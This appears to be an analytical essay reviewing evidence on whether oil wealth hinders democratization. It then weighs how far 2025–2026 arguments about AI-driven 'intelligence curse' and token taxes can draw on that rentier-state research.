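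Wiens and colleagues did not use fixed effects because, in a model of yes-or-no outcomes, these exclude any country that never changes, as there is nothing to compare it with. In their data that would remove 83 of the 166 countries, including 58 that were autocracies throughout. If oil works by preventing change, these are the countries where it worked best.

But the method they chose instead, random effects, assumes that a country's lasting characteristics are unrelated to its oil, which Haber and Menaldo dispute. A statistical test found no evidence against this assumption. In the main results, however, the model attributed almost none of the variation to lasting differences between countries. The estimates therefore depend heavily on comparisons between countries and can do little to answer Menaldo.

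In *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival*, Wright, Frantz and Geddes (2013) kept the unchanging countries in the analysis while still following each one over time. They split oil income into a country's average over the whole period, which captures differences between countries, and its distance from that average in a given year, which captures changes within them. They also distinguished dictatorships that gave way to democracy from those that gave way to another dictatorship. Their data cover 114 countries from 1947 to 2007.

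Countries with more oil on average were less likely to democratize. But when a country's oil income rose above its own average, its chance of democratizing did not change noticeably, while the risk that rival autocrats would take over fell. Iran's revolution and the coups in Iraq in 1968 and Libya in 1969 were takeovers of this kind. Wright and colleagues also found higher military spending in dictatorships with more oil income, and suggest that this spending may deter coups.

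Wright and colleagues' result on democratization challenges Andersen and Ross as well as Wiens and colleagues. It did not depend on using one-year changes, as it held when they averaged oil income over as many as eight years. It was also not limited to the years before 1980. In the later period, the estimated effect of a rise in oil income on democratization was slightly positive (0.164, with a standard error of 0.23). But the estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.6. A negative effect at the lower end would be nearly as large as the one they found on takeovers by rivals. Autocracies in their data became democratic in only about 2 per cent of years, so a moderate effect would be easy to miss.

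Wright and colleagues reran a test in which Haber and Menaldo had found that oil made democratic transitions more likely. With all 165 countries and no fixed effects, the estimate was −1.02. Dropping the 85 countries that never changed, such as the stable Gulf monarchies, raised it to 0.25. Adding fixed effects, which compare each country with itself over time, raised it to 1.33. More than half of the total increase therefore came from leaving countries out. The positive estimate also shrank and lost statistical significance when Wright and colleagues allowed lasting differences between countries to vary with the type of government.

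Smith and Waldner argue that the curse, if there is one, is confined to the major oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Since the early 1980s, Latin American producers have become democratic, African producers have mostly made some progress and then stalled, and results in Southeast Asia have been mixed. Indonesia and Mexico, both major producers and long-standing dictatorships, democratized at the end of the twentieth century.

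Smith and Waldner also see survivorship bias in the data on the small principalities of the peninsula's eastern shore. Data sets include the small monarchies that lasted as independent states and omit any that did not, which can make oil look like a general cause of durable monarchy. When they corrected for this, they found no evidence of a curse. They think oil may have helped new democracies in some regions to last, and they do not conclude that it has no effect.

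Two other results suggest that they go somewhat too far. Ross's estimate shrank but did not vanish when he allowed for the Arabian Peninsula. When Wright and colleagues estimated the effect for countries outside the Middle East and North Africa, those with more oil on average were still less likely to democratize. However, both findings come from comparing countries with one another, so they show that the pattern extends beyond the Gulf but not that oil caused it.

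### How much of this is about taxes?

A state with oil may stay autocratic for reasons that have little to do with taxes. Wiens and colleagues divide the explanations into demand-side ones, mainly Ross's taxation effect, and supply-side ones, in which rulers use rent for patronage and repression. A lower rate of democratic transitions is equally consistent with both.

The finding about rival autocrats fits the supply side better. To an officer considering a coup, how well paid and well armed the ruler's other troops are matters much more than whether ordinary people pay income tax. The modest link Ross found between oil and military budgets may therefore have had as much to do with keeping soldiers loyal as with repressing civilians.

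Fiscal reliance, measured as a share of revenue, comes closest to measuring the demand side. When Andersen and Ross repeated their test with it, the estimate was 0.047 up to 1980 and 0.057 lower afterwards. They read the drop as the same pattern they had found for oil income, but it leaves an estimate of only −0.010 after 1980. The version that looks five years ahead gives a similar result (0.182 − 0.191 = −0.009). The positive association therefore disappeared after 1980 but hardly turned negative. With oil income per head, by contrast, the effect became clearly negative once the break was set at 1982 or later. We would expect this difference if the amount of money rulers had to spend mattered more than their freedom from taxpayers. The evidence is thin because it comes from 18 countries, all reliant on resources.

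That leaves the association Ross found in 2001 between taxes and democracy. He considered whether democracy might lead to higher taxes, and thought not, because elected governments should be reluctant to impose taxes that people dislike. But if people pay more willingly when they have a say, as in Bates and Lien's model, a government that becomes democratic for reasons unrelated to taxes will find it easier to tax them. The one-year gap between Ross's tax figures and his democracy scores does little to show which came first.

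## 2025 and 2026: what writers on AI take from the theory

Since 2025, writers on AI have used the taxation effect to argue that governments might stop needing their citizens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) considers how people could gradually lose influence over economies and governments. Most governments depend on taxes from people who work, so they gain from a skilled and productive population. If AI systems did much of the work instead, more revenue would come from the profits on those systems, and governments would have less reason to foster human skills. The paper cites Beblawi and Luciani's 1987 book for the claim that people who pay no tax take less part in politics and that the state can use its wealth to keep elites and the army loyal.

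*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) applies Luciani's argument about allocation states to companies as well as governments. The title adapts "resource curse", the name for the tendency of resource-rich countries to do worse than others. The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most economically valuable work better than people. In one example, set in 2030, an AI system does a junior employee's work faster and better for $10,000 a year, at least 80 per cent less than the employee costs. A company that buys it has little reason to hire or train juniors, and later systems replace their managers too. Governments likewise lose their reason to pay for schools, because educated people no longer bring in revenue.

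Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, repeat the argument about governments to support a new tax. It would be a surcharge on tokens, the fragments of text that language models process and AI companies bill for. Irwin and colleagues want governments to introduce the tax before they lose the incentive to do so.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Carvalho reaches a similar conclusion without relying on oil states. He argues that production and military power have always tied elites to the rest of the population. If AI and robots cut that tie, elites would have reason to undo reforms such as public education, and no reason to support a basic income for people who lose their jobs. Carvalho calls this a tail risk, an unlikely outcome with very bad consequences. If political scientists decided that oil has no effect on democracy,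 his argument would still stand, but the argument from taxes would lose its main historical evidence.

### Replacing the soldiers

In Ross's repression effect, oil money pays for soldiers and police. Kulveit and colleagues argue instead that AI might replace soldiers and police, who now restrain a government in two ways. If the government does too much harm to the people its soldiers come from, the soldiers may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Soldiers and police can also refuse particular orders. Automated surveillance and weapons would weaken both restraints. Oil never did, because a ruler with oil money still had to find officers and keep them loyal.

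Evidence from oil states therefore can't test the argument directly. In the closest finding, Wright and colleagues linked higher oil income to a lower risk of takeover by rival autocrats and suggested that military spending might be the reason. If paying soldiers well protects a dictator from coups, needing fewer soldiers might protect him further.

In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, Gunitsky (2026) doubts that AI can free dictators from depending on other people. Someone must build, maintain and retrain the systems, and the ruler can't judge that work. An engineer could delay a warning or make a recognition system fail at the right moment. The Russian government seems to know how much it needs such people. When IT specialists began to leave in 2022, it offered them deferments from conscription and subsidized their mortgages.

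Most autocracies will also have to rent the best systems from abroad. The United Arab Emirates plans to have AI agents run half of its federal government operations within two years, but OpenAI and Oracle will operate its new data centre. In June 2026 an American export order barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut both models off for everyone until the end of the month.

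Gunitsky has a good objection to the idea of a ruler who needs nobody, but a ruler's dependence on a few engineers would give ordinary citizens little power. The engineers could sell their help to a rival general as easily as to a crowd of protesters. Citizens may gain more from their own AI tools. Feldstein and colleagues (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, accept that AI has become a crucial tool of repression but point out that activists use it to organize and that autocrats now find it harder to hide corruption.

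### Neglect or benefits?

Drago and Laine expect governments to stop spending on people. Under Ross's spending effect, rulers do the opposite and use oil money for benefits that keep people quiet. Drago and Laine recognize this conflict and quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which show both outcomes. Each country had resource rents of slightly more than $8,000 per person from 1995 to 2014. In Oman, child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the figure was still 109 in 2010, and most people remained very poor while the president's circle kept the money.

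Eibl and Hertog think rulers with oil would rather keep the rents but build welfare states when they fear a revolt. One oil-rich country got hospitals and another did not, though neither ruler relied on taxpayers, so the lack of taxes can't explain the difference. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler can take back concessions, and that surveillance and cheap drones may make revolt hopeless. Their prediction that rulers will neglect people therefore depends at least as much on the replacement of soldiers as on the loss of taxes.

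Irwin and colleagues leave out this variation. They name Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as states that live on oil and write that "most of their citizens live in abject poverty". This is very hard to believe of Oman. Rents of $8,000 a year come to about $22 a day per person, roughly ten times the $2.15 a day that the World Bank has used as its line for extreme poverty. An average doesn't show how the money is distributed, but Oman has so few child deaths that most of its people are unlikely to be destitute. The World Bank classes both Oman and Saudi Arabia as high-income countries. Saudi Arabia does have poor and neglected regions, as Okruhlik showed, but that doesn't mean most of its citizens are poor. Venezuela has had mass poverty since its economy collapsed in the 2010s, but oil income was falling then, so this is weak evidence about what governments do when they have plenty of rent.

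The Congo is a better example for the neglect argument. Drago and Laine cite a World Bank estimate that 73.5 per cent of people there lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024, despite enormous mineral wealth. They contrast it with Norway, whose oil fund holds more than $300,000 per person, and attribute Norway's success to its decades as a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil. They also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that countries that were already fairly democratic avoided the political harm that followed oil discoveries elsewhere. Another way to avoid the harm is to build up industries that employ many people, but Drago and Laine expect governments to have less interest in this with AI, because AI does not run out as oil does.

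One reader of the essays objected that Norway and the Congo differ in too many ways for the comparison to show anything. Drago answered with a list of historical studies. In one, Terry Lynn Karl argued that states that depend on the same export come to resemble each other, unless they built strong institutions beforehand. Another described nineteenth-century Peru, which earned so much from selling guano (bird droppings) to Europe as fertilizer that it abolished other taxes.

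These cases make the mechanism more believable, but they do not answer the objection, because Norway and the Congo differ in many other ways. The proper response is to follow each country over time, and when Haber and Menaldo did so, they found no general harm from oil. Drago also mentioned that Karl's book has nearly 5,000 citations, but citations are weak evidence for the theory. Ross's article had almost 4,000 when Smith and Waldner argued that there was no general curse.

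Norway remained a democracy despite its oil wealth, which raises a further difficulty for the forecast. Wiens and colleagues found that resource income made no appreciable difference to whether existing democracies survived. Many of the countries that would adopt AI early are long-standing democracies, so on the oil evidence they look more like Norway than like a typical oil state. The forecast would apply to them only if AI did something oil did not, such as replace soldiers and officials.

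### How close is AI income to oil rent?

Beblawi's first condition was that rent predominate in the economy, and today's governments are far from depending on income from AI. Taxes on labour make up nearly half of government revenue in developed countries, according to Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI*. Brookings' *Future tax policy* puts labour's share of United States federal tax revenue at about three quarters, using 2023 data.

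Drago and Laine suggest watching corporate taxes, which supplied 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. That share covers all companies, of which AI firms are a small part, and it would have to more than triple to reach the 40 per cent that Luciani required of an allocation state. Drago and Laine set a looser standard, since they count Norway as a rentier state although, by their figures, oil provides only about 30 per cent of its state revenue. They put oil's share at 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia and mining's share at about a third in the Congo. Irwin and colleagues also call Norway a rentier state, while recommending that other countries copy one of its methods against tax evasion.

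Beblawi also required that only a few people produce the wealth. No large economy meets this condition now, but one plausibly could if AI automates most work, because a handful of companies with small workforces could then produce much of its output.

The rent must also come from abroad. The leading AI companies are in the United States and China, so those two countries might receive something like external rent from foreign customers, but most other countries would be paying it. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), which models the United Kingdom, the profits from AI leave the country as licence fees. Suppose a British firm earns 100 from automated work and pays 90 to a foreign AI company to use its model. The fee is deductible, so the firm pays tax on only 10. At a rate of 25 per cent, the government collects 2.5.

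This example also shows why AI income fails Beblawi's last condition, that the government be the main recipient. Oil states met it by owning the oil or taking most of the profit. AI companies now keep their profits after tax, and automation may reduce government revenue relative to the size of the economy. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that most European countries tax labour more heavily than capital. If the rates were 35 and 20 per cent, for example, the tax collected on €100 of income would fall from €35 to €20 when that income moved from wages to capital.

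In the main scenario for the European Union, automation makes the economy 12 per cent larger, but the budget deficit still grows by nearly one percentage point of value added (roughly GDP). That assumes public services expand as people demand more of them. If governments held services at their present level in real terms, the deficit would fall by 1.5 points. That saving disappears if foreign investors own the new capital, because much of the income is then not taxed domestically.

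If Bastani and colleagues are right, the early years of automation would look less like an oil boom, which fills the treasury without money from taxpayers, and more like Jordan in the 1980s, when foreign income fell and people pressed harder for representation. Governments would become less dependent on citizens only later, and only if they found a way to tax AI.

AI companies might not earn much rent to tax. Another reader of Drago's work pointed out that an oilfield keeps most of its value whatever its owner does, while an AI company must keep spending to stay ahead of its competitors. A company that must reinvest everything to keep its place earns little rent. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* similarly argues that strong competition among AI developers would shrink the rent and benefit consumers, but leave nothing to tax.

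Another critic thought advanced AI might act on its own goals instead of behaving like a resource. Drago replied that he claimed only that the incentives are similar. That is enough for his argument about employers, because a company with thin profits may still have no use for workers. But the comparison with rentier states also requires rent, and a government can't live on rent that competition has removed.

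### If governments took the profits

Andersen and Ross, who did not write about AI, argue that oil slowed democratization only after governments had taken most of the profit from foreign companies. If AI followed the same pattern, the rentier danger would be small while private companies kept the profits and would grow once governments collected them. But the role of ownership is uncertain even for oil.

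This makes some popular remedies look less safe. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a public fund that would own part of the large AI companies and have seats on their boards. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* welcomes the plan because it would give the public a voice in the companies' decisions. Kulveit and colleagues worry that if citizens live on AI wealth handed out by the state, they would have lost their economic influence over the government, and the government would have gained economic influence over them. Board seats would remove that worry only if voters could still control the people who fill them.

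Leaving the profits with the companies also has risks, one of which follows from extending Dunning's model to AI. Oil can calm the conflict between rich and poor, but AI profits owned by a country's own rich would sharpen it. Suppose the rich earn 100 and pay 40 in tax. If AI doubles their income and the tax rate stays the same, they pay 80 and have twice as much to gain from overthrowing the government that taxes them. AI would be more likely to calm the conflict in a country whose government collected AI income from foreign customers.

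Companies can resist a tax by milder means than a coup. In Bates and Lien's model, the owners of mobile wealth get the best terms from a ruler, and AI companies can move profits between countries more easily than merchants could move silver. *Can Fossil-Fuel Wealth Weaken Even Strong Democracies?*, a guest post by Ariel Paz-Sawicki published by Adipudi (2026), describes a natural gas dispute that suggests what the bargaining might look like. When Israel's finance minister tried to tax the profits from new offshore gas fields in 2010, the industry hired dozens of former regulators, and the Obama administration intervened for the Texan company that operated the fields. The government still raised the tax in 2011 and doubled the public's share, though Paz-Sawicki calls the victory short-lived. Irwin and colleagues expect similar pressure over token taxes, because the United States has already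 threatened tariffs against countries that tax its digital companies.

The token tax would be quite unlike an oil royalty. Irwin and colleagues would charge it in the country where people use the AI, and only on final consumption, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt. This resembles value-added tax, which Kato linked to democratization. AI companies might pass some or all of the tax on to their customers, and if the taxation effect is real, a tax that many people notice paying might help to keep a government accountable. But if most people lived on state benefits, the government would be taxing money it had given them, and they would have very little to withhold.
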